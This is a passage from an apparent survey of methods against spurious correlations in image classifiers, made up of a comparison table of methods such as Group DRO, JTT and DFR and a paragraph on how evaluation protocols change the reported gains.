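| Input-gradient penalties | Class labels; later version adds unlabeled images | Labeled OOD data | Yes | Average accuracy: 2 on BAR, 1 on PACS, 7 on Camelyon17 | Rarely measured | Up to dozens of small classifiers on frozen features |
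| Disagreement (D-BAT, DivDis, ACE) | Unlabeled target data | A few target labels or a labeled validation set | Yes | 75 on Waterbirds-CC; 17 to 20 on Waterbirds for DivDis and ACE | Under 1 point in one CIFAR-10 test | Two or more models or heads |
| Suppression of early features | Class labels | Data without the correlation | Sometimes | Average accuracy: 20 on BAR | Severe if the erased feature is the core one | An auxiliary network, or up to 50 rounds of training |
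| Group DRO and group balancing | Group labels for all training data | Group labels | No | 5 to 7 over four datasets, against well-tuned ERM | Up to 3 points for Group DRO | One run per setting; subsampling is much faster |
| Upweighting errors (JTT) | Class labels | Group labels | No | 16 over four datasets | About 4 points below the best method | Two runs per setting |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | Small held-out set with group labels | Part of the same set | Only if the held-out set has counterexamples and the network has learned the core feature | 21 over four datasets | 1 to 5 points | Minutes after one ERM run |
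| Edited training images | Edits that change a shortcut but not the label | Checks on a sample of the edits | Yes | 20 on Waterbirds with exact edits, 6 with generated ones | Large if the core feature is weak | Image generation and retraining |

The measured gain can depend as much on the evaluation protocol as on the method. JTT's average gain is 16 points in its own paper, 11 in Alavi's comparison and 0.2 in SubpopBench without group labels. Group DRO gains 7 points over the well-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues but 29 over Alavi's ERM, which was tuned less thoroughly and tested on harder datasets.
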